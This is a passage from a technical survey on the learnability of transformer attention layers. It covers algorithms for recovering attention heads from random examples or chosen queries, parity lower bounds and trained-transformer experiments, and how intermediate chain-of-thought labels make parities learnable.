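Most of the conditions require that the heads differ from one another and that no single direction dominates a matrix. The first property depends on the similarity of two matrices, which is the cosine of the angle between them when treated as vectors of their entries. The second depends on a matrix's effective rank, which is the sum of its squared entries divided by the square of the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The effective rank is $d$ for the $d \times d$ identity matrix and 1 for a matrix with a single nonzero row.

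| Condition | Parity layers in the lower bound |
|---|---|
| Any two attention matrices have a similarity near 0 | Paired heads have similarity −1 |
| Attention matrices have an effective rank above some power of $\log d$ | Effective rank 1 |
| No row or column of an attention matrix dominates | One row contains all the nonzero entries |
| Any two projection matrices have a similarity well below $1/m$ | Paired heads have similarity −1 |
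| Projection matrices have an effective rank well above $m^3T\log d$ | Effective rank 1 |
| The number of heads $m$ is at most about $\log d$ | Any $m$ much smaller than $d$ |

The attention matrices must also have comparable sizes and be large enough that the heads sometimes concentrate on one or two tokens. Their entries must not lie on a regular grid.

Chen and Li call the conditions fairly generic, and many of them hold after small random changes to the matrices. But they apply to very large layers. With two heads and $d=1{,}000$, the similarity between attention matrices can be at most about 1/4,300, while two random matrices of this size typically have a similarity of about 1/1,000. The sequence must also be much shorter than $d^{1/4}$, which is only 10 for $d=10{,}000$.

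### How the algorithm works

The first phase estimates the sum of the projection matrices. For each example, the learner adds up the input tokens to get a row $s$ and the output tokens to get a row $t$. It then averages $s^\top t$ over the examples and divides by $T$. If all the attention matrices are 0, every output token equals $\frac1T s\sum_iW_i$, so $t=s\sum_iW_i$. Since the average of $s^\top s$ is $T$ times the identity matrix, the result is exactly $\sum_iW_i$. For other attention matrices that meet the conditions, the estimate is only approximate, however many examples the learner has. One step of gradient descent on the projection matrix of a single head, with both of the head's matrices starting at 0, would give the same estimate.

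In the second phase, the learner looks for inputs on which all the heads have nearly the same attention weights. On such an input, the layer behaves like one head with projection matrix $\sum_iW_i$. The learner can test for this by using linear regression to check whether an output token is close to some weighted average of the input tokens, multiplied by the estimate of $\sum_iW_i$. If the fit is good, the heads must have nearly agreed, and the regression also gives their common weights.

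Each such input gives information about the attention matrices, because the logarithm of the ratio of two softmax weights is the difference between two scores. If every head gives tokens $b$ and $c$ the weights 0.8 and 0.2 when computing the first output token, then

$$x_1\Theta_i(x_b-x_c)^\top=\ln 4\approx1.39$$

for every $i$. This is a linear equation that all the attention matrices satisfy. To allow for errors, the learner turns each equation into a pair of inequalities. Together they enclose a convex region close to the set of all combinations $\sum_i c_i\Theta_i$ whose coefficients add up to 1. With two heads, this set is the line through $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$.

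Agreement between the heads becomes exponentially rarer as the number of heads grows. If five heads each picked one of ten tokens independently, they would all pick the same one on only one input in 10,000. The algorithm also needs the agreement to be precise, and it uses $(dT)^{\Theta(m)}$ examples in total.

The third phase improves the estimate of $\sum_iW_i$. The learner takes the matrix in the region with the smallest sum of squared entries, which is close to an average of the true attention matrices with substantial weight on each. It uses this matrix to find inputs where each token attends almost entirely to one other token, because every true head is then reasonably likely to do the same. Small errors in the scores barely change such attention patterns. For example, a token whose score is 10 higher than nine others gets 99.96% of the weight, and with a lead of 9 it still gets 99.89%.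 Linear regression on these inputs gives a much more accurate estimate of the sum.

In the fourth phase, the learner uses the better estimate to repeat the search for agreeing heads, which yields a much tighter region. In the fifth phase, it uses this region to find the $m$-dimensional space spanned by the attention matrices, then covers that space with a fine grid. In the last phase, it tries every choice of $m$ grid points as the attention matrices, finds the projection matrices for each choice by regression, and keeps the layer with the lowest error on fresh examples.

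The running time of $(dT)^{O(m^3)}$ comes from this final search. The grid needs a spacing of about $(dT)^{-O(m)}$ in $m$ dimensions, so it has $(dT)^{O(m^2)}$ points, and the learner chooses $m$ of them. The time is polynomial for any fixed number of heads, but far from practical. With $d=1{,}000$, $T=5$ and two heads, $(dT)^{m^3}$ is about $4\times10^{29}$.

Since the lower bounds concern other layers, they don't show that this exponential dependence on $m$ is necessary for the layers the algorithm covers.

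### Attention without softmax

Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights, without exponentials or division by a total. Yau and colleagues learn it by turning the problem into ordinary linear regression. Let $q$ be the last token. Entry $a$ of its output is

$$\sum_{j,k,l}\Big(\sum_i(\Theta_i)_{lk}(W_i)_{ja}\Big)\Big(q_l\sum_b x_{bk}x_{bj}\Big).$$

The second bracket contains only input values, so the learner can compute it for every choice of $j$, $k$ and $l$. The first bracket contains the unknowns, and the output is linear in them.

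The first worked example used the tokens (1, 1) and (1, −1), with the first as $q$. Its attention matrix had a single 1 in the bottom right corner, so only terms with $k=l=2$ contribute. For $j=1$ the second bracket is 1·(1·1 + (−1)·1) = 0, and for $j=2$ it is 1·(1 + 1) = 2. Multiplying (0, 2) by the example's projection matrix gives the output (4, 0).

The $d^4$ unknown coefficients form a $d^2\times d^2$ matrix, which has rank at most $m$ if the layer has $m$ heads. Enforcing this limit would make the regression hard to solve, so Yau and colleagues drop it and use least squares. They then split the resulting matrix into at most $d^2$ products of a column and a row. Each product gives one head, with the column reshaped into a $d\times d$ attention matrix and the row into a projection matrix. The learner may therefore return 100 heads for $d=10$ even if the true layer has one.

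With probability at least $1-\delta$, the method's error is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best linear attention layer. It needs on the order of $(d^4+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples and runs in polynomial time. Unlike the softmax algorithm, it makes no assumption about the matrices or the input distribution. The guarantee also holds when the labels don't come from a linear attention layer.

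A learned layer can have low error on one distribution and still give wrong outputs on other inputs. Yau and colleagues show that if the products in the second bracket, after merging duplicates, are linearly independent on the training data, then all linear attention layers that perfectly fit exact labels compute the same function on every input. Gaussian inputs meet this condition, but uniform ±1 inputs don't, because $\sum_b x_{bj}^2$ equals $T$ for every $j$. A learner therefore can't separate the coefficients of these terms using ±1 data, though it can still predict well on new ±1 inputs.

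Extra heads also helped gradient descent in the paper's experiments. On data generated by a single linear attention head, networks with more heads learned faster than networks with more layers and matched the regression method.

### Why choosing the inputs helps

With value queries, a learner can find a parity in $n+1$ queries by flipping one bit at a time. With random examples and $n=100$, it would need about $1.6\times10^{14}$ examples to expect even one pair that differs in exactly one position. Queries still make the problem easy when there is noise, provided the noise is independent for each query. At a noise rate of 0.1, the learner can make each of the 101 queries 15 times and take the majority answer, which finds $S$ with probability above 99%.

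### One head with value queries

Isolating one unknown at a time also works for a softmax head. Bhattamishra and colleagues consider a head that outputs a single number for the last token, so a vector $v$ with $d$ entries replaces the projection matrix.

The learner can again use one-token inputs to find how the head transforms a token. Querying $e_i$, the token with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, returns $v_i$, so the learner knows $v$ after $d$ queries.

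Next, the learner queries two tokens, $q+u$ followed by $q$. Their scores with the last token differ by $q\Theta u^\top$, so the output is

$$q\cdot v+\sigma(q\Theta u^\top)\,(u\cdot v),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The learner knows $q$, $u$ and $v$. If $u\cdot v$ is not 0, it can solve for the value $p$ of the sigmoid and compute $q\Theta u^\top=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When $q=e_j$ and $u=e_l$, this value is the entry of $\Theta$ in row $j$ and column $l$.

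For example, let $v=(0,2)$ and let $\Theta$ again have a single 1 in its bottom right corner. To find that entry, the learner queries the tokens (0, 2) and (0, 1), and the output is 3.462. Subtracting $q\cdot v=2$ and dividing by $u\cdot v=2$ gives $p=0.731$, so the entry is $\ln(0.731/0.269)=1$. To find the entry to its left, $u=(1,0)$ doesn't work because $v_1=0$. The learner uses $u=(1,1)$ instead and finds that the two entries in the bottom row add up to 1, so the left one is 0.

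This takes $d+d^2$ queries in total, or on the order of $rd$ if $\Theta$ has rank at most $r$. For $d=4{,}096$ and heads of dimension $r=128$, $rd$ is about 520,000 and $d^2$ is about 17 million.

Inexact outputs are a problem when one token gets nearly all the weight. Weights of 0.9999 and 0.99999 correspond to score differences of 9.2 and 11.5, so a tiny error in the output causes a large error in the estimate of $\Theta$. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this by scaling the tokens so that the score difference stays between −½ and ½. About $d^2$ approximate answers are then enough, provided the nonzero entries of $v$ are not too small and the learner knows a bound on the size of $\Theta$.

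A learner that chooses its inputs can even remove the effect of a layer of ReLU units placed after the head, as long as the units have no constant terms. Negating all the tokens negates the head's output, as in the parity construction. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$, subtracting the network's output on $-X$ from its output on $X$ removes the ReLU nonlinearity.

### Separating several heads

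With several heads, the learner sees only the sum of their outputs, so it can't invert each sigmoid separately. Kim and Kim solve this by repeating a token. They query one copy of $q+u$ followed by $z$ copies of $q$, and subtract the output for $q$ alone. What remains is

$$R(z)=\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{c_i\rho_i}{z+\rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=e^{q\Theta_iu^\top},\quad c_i=u\cdot v_i.$$

This is a ratio of two polynomials in $z$, with a pole (a point where the denominator is 0) at $-\rho_i$ for each head. The ratio has $2m$ unknown coefficients, so its values at $z=1,2,\dots,2m$ determine it.

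Suppose there are two heads and the four values are 7/6, 5/6, 13/20 and 8/15. Solving four linear equations gives

$$R(z)=\frac{3z+4}{z^2+3z+2}=\frac{1}{z+1}+\frac{2}{z+2}.$$

The poles are at −1 and −2, so the heads have $\rho=1$ and $\rho=2$. The corresponding values of $q\Theta_iu^\top$ are 0 and 0.69, and $c_i=1$ for both heads.

To match values to heads when it changes $u$ or $q$, the learner also queries sums of its chosen vectors. Suppose a second vector $u'$ gives the values 1 and 5, and the sum $u+u'$ gives 1.69 and 5. Each head's value for $u+u'$ is the sum of its values for $u$ and $u'$, so the 0 must go with the 5 and the 0.69 with the 1. The other pairing would have produced 1 and 5.69. When the learner chooses its vectors at random, the probability that values from different heads add up to an observed value is 0.

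The learner repeats this for $2d^2-1$ pairs of vectors, using $2m$ queries for each pair. One more query, for a single token, brings the total to $4md^2-2m+1$. Because this total is polynomial in the number of heads, the method also recovers the layers in both lower bounds. The cryptographic bound assumes random inputs, so it does not apply to a learner that can choose them.

In practice, recovery depends heavily on how much the outputs are rounded. With 180-digit outputs, Kim and Kim recovered every head in all their tests, including layers with $d=128$ and eight heads. When they rounded the outputs to double precision, about 16 digits, they recovered the parameters accurately in 99 of 100 runs for $d=3$ and two heads, but in only one of 100 runs with four heads and in none with eight.

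### A single softmax head from random examples

For a single head ($m=1$), Chen and Li's algorithm runs in polynomial time. The conditions on similarity between heads no longer apply, but the others do, including those on effective rank and sequence length. Chen and Li point out that most earlier work on training a single head used tasks that other algorithms solve trivially. The difficulty in that work was proving that gradient descent succeeds.

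Linear algebra can learn most single heads when the outputs are exact and there are only two tokens. Both output tokens are weighted averages of $x_1W$ and $x_2W$, so their difference is a multiple of $(x_1-x_2)W$. The multiple is unknown, but the direction gives $d-1$ linear equations in the entries of $W$. If $W$ is invertible, slightly more than $d$ examples typically determine it up to a constant factor, and any one output token then fixes the factor. Once the learner has $W$, it can compute the softmax weights and invert the sigmoid, as with value queries. Each example gives two linear equations in the entries of $\Theta$, so about 5,000 examples are enough for $d=100$. The method fails if the two tokens always have the same attention weights, and it needs exact outputs, as Gaussian elimination does for parities. With several heads, the difference is a sum of multiples of $(x_1-x_2)W_i$,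 so its direction no longer gives equations for any one matrix.

Other recent work studies heads with Gaussian inputs and a very large token dimension $d$. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) considers a head with a symmetric attention matrix and assumes that the learner sees the softmax weights, which makes the problem easier. For two tokens and a full-rank matrix, it calculates that exact recovery becomes possible at about $d^2/4$ examples, which is 2,500 for $d=100$. Counting unknowns gives a similar figure. At $d=100$, a symmetric matrix has 5,050 unknown entries and each example reveals two independent weights, so about 2,525 examples are needed.

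The calculation uses the replica method, a heuristic from statistical physics. A polynomial-time algorithm designed for the task reached the predicted error in experiments, and gradient descent also seemed to achieve exact recovery at the same threshold. So in this setting there is no sign that the examples determine more than a fast algorithm can find.

Whether gradient descent makes progress can depend on how the attention matrix is parametrized. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova et al., 2026) analyses SGD with a fresh example at every step. If training adjusts $\Theta$ directly from an uninformative start, the gradient can remain uninformative, much as it does for a parity when all the weights start at 0. If instead $\Theta=AA^\top$ and training adjusts $A$, about $d^2\log d$ examples are usually enough to begin aligning $\Theta$ with the target.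 The diagonal entries of $AA^\top$ are never negative, so two matrices of this form overlap from the start, which gives the gradient a useful direction.

Practical attention uses separate query and key matrices, so $\Theta=QK^\top$. In that case, Xu and colleagues found that training first shifts the average score quickly and changes the rest of the matrix much more slowly. If the early shift breaks the symmetry of the starting point, learning again begins within about $d^2\log d$ examples. Otherwise, it stalls over that many examples.

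Several other results describe how well attention heads can fit their training data. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) gives exact formulas for the training and test errors of one head with a symmetric attention matrix. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) characterises the multi-head layers that minimise the training error plus a small penalty on large weights, when the number of examples is proportional to $d$. An algorithm still has to find such a minimum, and according to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), Wu and others proved that gradient descent does so for shallow softmax transformers with more parameters than they need. But fitting the training data doesn't ensure accuracy on new inputs, since networks can memorise parity examples without learning to predict new ones.

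The order of parameter updates can also matter. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, trained one softmax head to recognise whether a string contains a particular symbol, without telling it which of $d$ symbols to look for. They proved that gradient descent succeeds with on the order of $d\ln d$ examples if it takes one step on the output weights, then one on the attention weights, and then updates only the output weights for the rest of training. If the attention step comes first, training fails for at least one symbol, however long the output weights train afterwards. Training only the attention weights or only the output weights also fails.

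A simpler algorithm also solves this task easily. It crosses out every symbol that appears in a string labeled "no", and soon only the right symbol is left.

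## Do trained transformers run into the barrier?

The lower bounds for parities are restrictive only when there are very many possible hidden sets $S$. Researchers have trained transformers on much smaller parity problems, giving them only the input bits and the final label. In 2022, Barak and colleagues' simplified transformer learned parities with up to four relevant bits out of 30. Later results are mixed, and some transformers failed on problems too small for the lower bounds to explain the failure.

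### Finding the bits with attention

In *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) studied a transformer in which training only has to find the relevant bits. It has one attention layer with $k$ heads and one token per bit. The tokens' position vectors lie on a circle, and two numbers per head determine where on the circle that head attends. A small feed-forward network, with weights fixed in advance, computes the parity from the number of 1s among the attended bits.

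In their experiment, with $n=20$ and $k=3$, training therefore adjusted only six numbers. After 30 passes over the data, the heads typically attended to the three relevant bits, out of 1,140 possible sets of three.

They also proved that the network can stay small only if its attention is trained. With frozen attention, some position receives little weight from every head on most inputs, so flipping the bit there hardly changes what the feed-forward network receives. If the hidden set contains that position, the error stays close to that of guessing unless the number of heads or the size of the output weights grows with $n$. A plain feed-forward network needs at least $n$ parameters, because it needs a connection to every bit that might be relevant.

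A model with few parameters may still need many training steps. Han and Ghoshdastidar's convergence theorem assumes exact gradients, averaged over all $2^n$ inputs. The progress it guarantees per step contains a factor of $1/2^{n+1}$, which is about one in two million for $n=20$.

In the February 2025 version, the proof of that theorem also contains a sign error. When a head's score for one position rises, softmax lowers the weights of all other positions, but the proof's formula raises them. The proof relies on this formula to show that the gradients from different inputs never oppose each other, but with the correct sign they sometimes do. The evidence that trained heads find $S$ is therefore the 20-bit experiment.

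### Noisy input bits

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, trained transformers on parities with $n=20$ and $k=4$, using 5,000 examples. After computing each label, they flipped each input bit with probability $p$. The label then disagrees with the parity of the noisy bits whenever an odd number of the four relevant bits have flipped, so for a parity, this input noise is the same as label noise. The label noise rate is about 0.3 for $p=0.1$, by the same formula as for sums of noisy labels.

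They compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read the bits in order and update a memory. At each noise level they trained 300 networks of each kind, with random starting weights and varying sizes and learning rates. The median transformer had 32,514 parameters and the median LSTM had 46,530. A run counted as a success if the network reached 95% accuracy on noiseless inputs.

Transformers and LSTMs did about equally well without noise, but with noise, some transformers still learned the parity while LSTMs almost never did. A large fraction of runs failed for both architectures, and almost every run either learned the parity or stayed near chance. Exhaustive search would solve the problem in well under a second, since checking 4,845 candidate sets on 5,000 examples takes 24 million evaluations.

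Transformers did much worse on random juntas of five to seven bits out of ten. Across 3,200 runs, they mostly failed to recover the noiseless function when the noise was substantial, although their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible. They failed because the best predictor from noisy bits can differ from the noiseless function, not because the relevant bits were hard to find. For example, suppose a function outputs −1 only when five particular bits are all −1, and $p=0.2$. Even if all five noisy bits are −1, the probability that the original bits were too is only $0.8^5\approx0.33$. The best prediction from noisy bits is therefore always +1, and a network that minimises its training error should learn this constant. For a parity, the best predictor from noisy bits is the parity itself, so success on parities is a poor guide to performance on other juntas.

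### More examples can slow training

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used larger hidden sets, containing half of the $n$ bits. The transformer had three layers and about 3.7 million parameters, and each training step used a batch of 256 examples. The table gives its average test accuracy on noiseless parities, in percent, over at least five runs.

| Training examples | Steps | $n=10$ | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
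|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 60 | 51 |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 98 | 90 | 74 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| fresh at every step | 10,000 | 79 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| 240,000 | 300,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |

With 10,000 steps, the transformer did better with 8,000 examples than with 80,000, and it did worst with fresh examples. With 80,000 examples and $n=18$, its accuracy was only 51% even on the training examples, so the problem was optimisation. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, more examples let it learn larger parities.

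At $n=12$, seeing each input more often can't fully explain why the smaller sets helped the transformer. There are only 4,096 possible inputs, so even 10,000 fresh batches contain each of them about 625 times. The main remaining difference is that a fixed sample contains some inputs more often than others, and this imbalance persists throughout training. Paren cites work by Liu and others that attributes similar speed-ups to both repetition and such sampling biases.

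The failure at $n=12$ is also far from any limit on statistical queries, since there are only 924 candidate sets. One of Paren's feed-forward networks, with about 1/35 as many parameters as the transformer, reliably learned parities with $n=22$ from 80,000 examples in 10,000 steps. With fresh examples, a feed-forward network with 2,000 parameters learned parities with $n=18$, while a transformer with 40,000 parameters had difficulty at $n=8$. The statistical query bound applies equally to both architectures, so it can't explain the gap.

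Some of the gap may come from the training settings. The transformer used a lower learning rate than the feed-forward network, as well as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Paren also flipped up to 40% of the labels. On average, this noise harmed the transformer relatively less than the feed-forward network, which often memorised the wrong labels. Larger values of $n$ harmed the transformer relatively more.

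### The parity of all the bits

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that transformers failed to learn the parity of all the input bits, a task with no hidden set to find. The transformer had four layers and a width of 256, and was trained on inputs of 8 to 256 bits, with 256 to 65,536 examples and five runs per setting. For eight-bit inputs, a table with 256 entries would give every answer, but even with 65,536 examples the transformer's accuracy on the training data was only between 49.7% and 59.1%.

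Transformers of this kind can represent parity, so Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation. Several theories of what transformers can express had correctly predicted that parity would be hard, but Altabaa and colleagues think the reason those theories gave was wrong.

The same architecture did learn sparse parities, though less reliably as the inputs grew longer. Altabaa and colleagues count a task as solved at a given length if at least one run gets 90% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy. The transformer solved sparse parity by this standard, but at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each length from 64 bits up.

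### Sensitivity and sharp solutions

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation based on sensitivity rather than search. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped individually, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. For 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for the full parity and about 8 for the majority. For a parity of $k$ bits, it is $k$, regardless of the input length $n$.

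Attention makes high sensitivity difficult because it takes averages. If a head averages 10,000 bits with values ±1, flipping one bit changes the average by 0.0002, and later layers must magnify this difference until it reverses the output. Layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the spread of its entries, can do this when the entries are almost equal. But it also magnifies errors. A small parameter change that shifts the average by 0.001 has the same effect as flipping five bits.

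Hahn and Rofin turned this into a theorem about transformers with outputs ±1 whose width is large compared with their depth. They shift the parameters by a small random amount and measure the average squared change in the output. For long inputs, this change is at least about

$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}.$$

For the full parity the ratio is 1, the same change as if every output were 0. Transformers that compute the full parity therefore sit at sharp, isolated points in parameter space, where training is unlikely to find them. For a parity of fixed size $k$, the ratio $k/n$ tends to 0, so the theorem does not imply that learning is hard. In experiments, the error around trained solutions became steeper with input length for parity but not for majority.

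Peters and colleagues found further evidence that transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity. Their target function outputs 1 only when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1. They chose a noise level at which a much less sensitive function predicts the labels almost equally well. The transformers moved towards the less sensitive function. When the training objective also included a carefully weighted reward for sensitivity, some of them learned the target.

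Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, replaced average sensitivity with the number of inputs at which no single flip changes the output. Parities have no such inputs, whatever their size, while for the majority function almost every input is one. They proved that if this number is too small, the parameters that compute the function at all lengths have zero volume, so random starting weights almost surely miss them. The threshold is

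$$n^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

for width $D$ and $L$ layers.

This result covers sparse parities and even the function that returns the first bit, which transformers learn easily in practice. One reason for the mismatch is that the theorem concerns very long inputs. For $D=256$ and $L=4$, the threshold is about $n^{27}$, which exceeds the total number of inputs until $n$ is a little over 200. Zero volume also doesn't by itself prevent learning. Linear regression often has a single best solution, which has zero volume, and gradient descent still converges to it. For parity, parameters close to a solution fail on long enough inputs but may be good enough at a fixed length.

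### Search or sensitivity?

The statistical query bound concerns the number of candidates for $S$, while Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns what happens around a solution. The table shows what each would predict for several functions on uniform inputs, with $k$ fixed as $n$ grows.

| Target | Candidate sets | Average sensitivity | Hard to search for? | Too sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all $n$ bits | 1 | $n$ | no | yes |
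| Parity of $k$ hidden bits | $\binom nk$ | $k$ | yes | no |
| Parity of $n/2$ hidden bits | $\binom{n}{n/2}$ | $n/2$ | yes | yes |
| AND of $k$ hidden bits | $\binom nk$ | $k/2^{k-1}$ | no | no |
| Majority of all $n$ bits | 1 | about $0.8\sqrt n$ | no | no |

Paren's experiments don't separate the two explanations, because both predict that a parity of half the bits is hard. Altabaa and colleagues' transformers learned majority, as both predict. They failed to learn the full parity, which favours the sensitivity explanation, with two reservations. Hahn and Rofin's theorem is about long inputs, so it doesn't strictly apply to eight bits. Also, Shoshani and Shamir proved that for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the gradient from random starting weights contains almost no information about the full parity, and the same may be true of transformers.

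For sparse parities, the declining success on longer inputs supports the search explanation, since the average sensitivity stays the same. With three hidden bits, for example, the number of candidate sets grows from 56 at $n=8$ to 41,664 at $n=64$. The AND of a few hidden bits is a useful control because the transformer still has to find their positions, but single-bit averages reveal them. Altabaa and colleagues' transformers learned this task efficiently. The comparison doesn't rule out Kövér and colleagues' version of the sensitivity account, though, because a sparse AND has many inputs at which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged, while a sparse parity has none.

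Recurrent networks give the clearest sign that computing a parity and identifying which bits matter are separate difficulties. These networks easily learn the full parity and extend it to longer inputs, according to earlier work that Hahn and Rofin cite. But LSTMs generally fail on sparse parities with more than 20 bits, even without noise, according to work that Peters and colleagues cite. Updating a memory after each bit makes the full parity easy to compute, but it doesn't help identify which bits matter.

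One of Altabaa and colleagues' results fits neither explanation well. They gave the transformer a list of bits and two or three indices, and the task was to output the parity of the bits at those indices. The input specifies the relevant positions, and only a few bits affect the answer. The transformer still failed, although it learned to retrieve a single indexed item at every length. It probably failed because retrieving only some of the indexed bits, like guessing only part of $S$ correctly, predicts the parity no better than chance.

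### What small problems can test

Success with three or four hidden bits is consistent with the statistical query lower bound. For four hidden bits out of 20, with the 5,000 examples that Peters and colleagues used, the bound is less than one query.

The failures don't show that the bound limits training either. Paren's transformer stayed at chance on 15 hidden bits out of 30, which have 155 million candidate sets. If a batch of 256 examples gives a tolerance of 1/16, the bound requires about 606,000 queries. A single training step exceeds that if each slope counts as a query, because it computes one for each of the transformer's roughly 3.7 million parameters. By the same rough count, the bound would restrict the longest runs, of 300,000 steps, only for inputs of about 52 bits or more. These slopes are far from the best choice of queries, so the transformer can fail on much smaller problems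 than the bound rules out.

Testing the exponent would require fixing $k$ and measuring how the number of training steps grows with $n$. Doubling $n$ multiplies $n^3$ by 8 and $n^4$ by 16, so the difference is hard to detect over a narrow range of sizes when many runs fail. Paren and Altabaa and colleagues instead limited the number of steps and recorded the accuracy reached. However, a run that ends at chance accuracy may have been making progress. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied delayed learning on several tasks, including parities of three bits out of 40, and found that the networks' internal representations improved gradually while accuracy on new inputs was still near chance.

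## How do intermediate steps and curricula make the same functions learnable?

Transformers that fail to learn a parity from its final labels alone often learn it quickly when the training data also include the steps of the calculation, known in language models as a chain of thought. For a parity, these steps are usually running products, starting with the first hidden bit, then the product of the first two, and so on up to the whole parity.

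### Four hidden bits, one at a time

Let the hidden set contain the positions $i_1,i_2,i_3,i_4$. Each example now has four labels instead of one:

$$z_1=x_{i_1},\qquad z_2=z_1x_{i_2},\qquad z_3=z_2x_{i_3},\qquad z_4=z_3x_{i_4}.$$

The last running product, $z_4$, is the ordinary parity label. For example, with six bits, $S=\{1,3,4,6\}$ and the input (−1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1), the running products are −1, 1, 1 and −1. Keeping the first label and multiplying each later one by the label before it gives −1, −1, 1 and −1, which are the four hidden bits.

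A learner that sees only averages can now find the positions one at a time. With $z_0=1$, the average of $z_{t-1}z_tx_j$ is 1 if $j=i_t$ and 0 otherwise. For $n=100$, 400 queries with a tolerance of 0.4 are enough. With only the final labels, there are 3.9 million candidate sets, and the learner needs at least about 630,000 queries at the same tolerance.

Intermediate steps save few examples. About 22 examples with final labels narrow the candidates to roughly one set, while 16 examples with running products identify all four positions with 99% confidence. The steps mainly shorten the search, by an amount that grows with $k$. For 50 hidden bits out of 100, the learner needs 5,000 queries instead of searching through $10^{29}$ sets.

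The steps can also form a tree. For four hidden bits, the first two labels could be $x_{i_1}x_{i_2}$ and $x_{i_3}x_{i_4}$, and the last label could be their product. Each of the first two is a parity of two unknown bits, so the learner has to test 4,950 pairs, but no step requires finding more than two bits at once.

### Theorems for gradient descent

Wies, Levine and Shashua gave the first general result in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022). They proved that a recurrent network can efficiently learn tasks that break down into polynomially many simple steps, each depending on only a few earlier results, when it is trained on those steps. Parity is their main example. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, point out that the proof uses a linear approximation of the network. The proof therefore doesn't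 explain how a network identifies the hidden bits.

Kim and Suzuki (2024) explain this for a transformer in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. Their network has one attention layer, which selects positions regardless of the bits they contain. A fixed function, such as $\varphi(u)=2u^2-1$, then turns the average of two ±1 bits into their product. The average is ±1 if the bits are equal and 0 if they differ, so $\varphi$ returns 1 or −1 respectively.

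Training starts with equal attention to all positions, so $u$ is the average of all $n$ bits. Suppose an intermediate label is $z=x_1x_2$. The gradient for the attention on position $j$ then contains the average of $z\,u\,x_j$. For $j=1$ this average is $1/n$, because $z\,x_1=x_2$ and $u$ contains the term $x_2/n$. By symmetry it is also $1/n$ for $j=2$, and it is 0 for every other position. One large gradient step is therefore enough to move the attention to positions 1 and 2.

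Kim and Suzuki proved that the network can learn the whole tree in one training step if it receives the correct earlier results as inputs while learning each later one, a method called teacher forcing. Without teacher forcing, errors in earlier results carry over into later ones. Kim and Suzuki showed that training can still succeed efficiently in this case, with additional data for checking the intermediate results. The training objective still includes the intermediate labels.

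They proved that without intermediate labels, any gradient method of finite precision needs a very large number of steps when $k$ is proportional to $n$. As in earlier bounds for gradient descent, this is because the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden set is too small to detect for most hidden sets. The bound doesn't cover Gaussian elimination, which finds the set from final labels alone.

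### The number of examples

Wen and colleagues compared the number of examples that a small transformer needs with and without running products. Their lower bound comes from limits on memory rather than from statistical queries. If training can store fewer than about $nk$ bits and passes over the data only a constant number of times, it needs $2^{\Omega(k)}$ examples to do better than chance on the final label. A one-layer transformer small enough for this bound to apply can still represent the parity.

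With running products as the intermediate steps, they proved that a one-layer transformer learns the parity from about $n$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, in a constant number of SGD steps. Given the current running product, only one input bit is correlated with the next product. The feed-forward layer first learns this correlation, which causes the attention to shift to that bit. The feed-forward layer then learns to combine the bit with the current product.

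The proof covers a simplified transformer with frozen token embeddings, and it requires $k$ to lie between $n/\log^5(n/\delta)$ and $n/\log^4(n/\delta)$, where δ is the probability of failure. Even with a million input bits and δ = 0.1, $k$ can only range from 1 to 14.

Their experiments used standard transformers and much larger hidden sets. With $n=100$ and a budget of ten million fresh examples, a transformer with one layer and one head failed for $k \ge 4$ when trained only on final labels. When the training data included running products, it succeeded for hidden sets of 20 to 100 bits. In a test with 20 hidden bits out of 40, each step attended mainly to the next hidden bit in the product.

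The lower bound doesn't apply to training that repeats the data many times. Most of the transformers learned parities of 6 bits out of 20 from final labels within 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples, though five passes were enough with running products.

### Intermediate labels that reveal the hidden set

*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) claims a similar gap for much simpler functions. The learner is a single softmax head with no feed-forward layer, and the target is an AND or OR of $k$ hidden bits, where $k$ is proportional to $n$. With intermediate labels, one gradient step moves the head's attention to the hidden bits.

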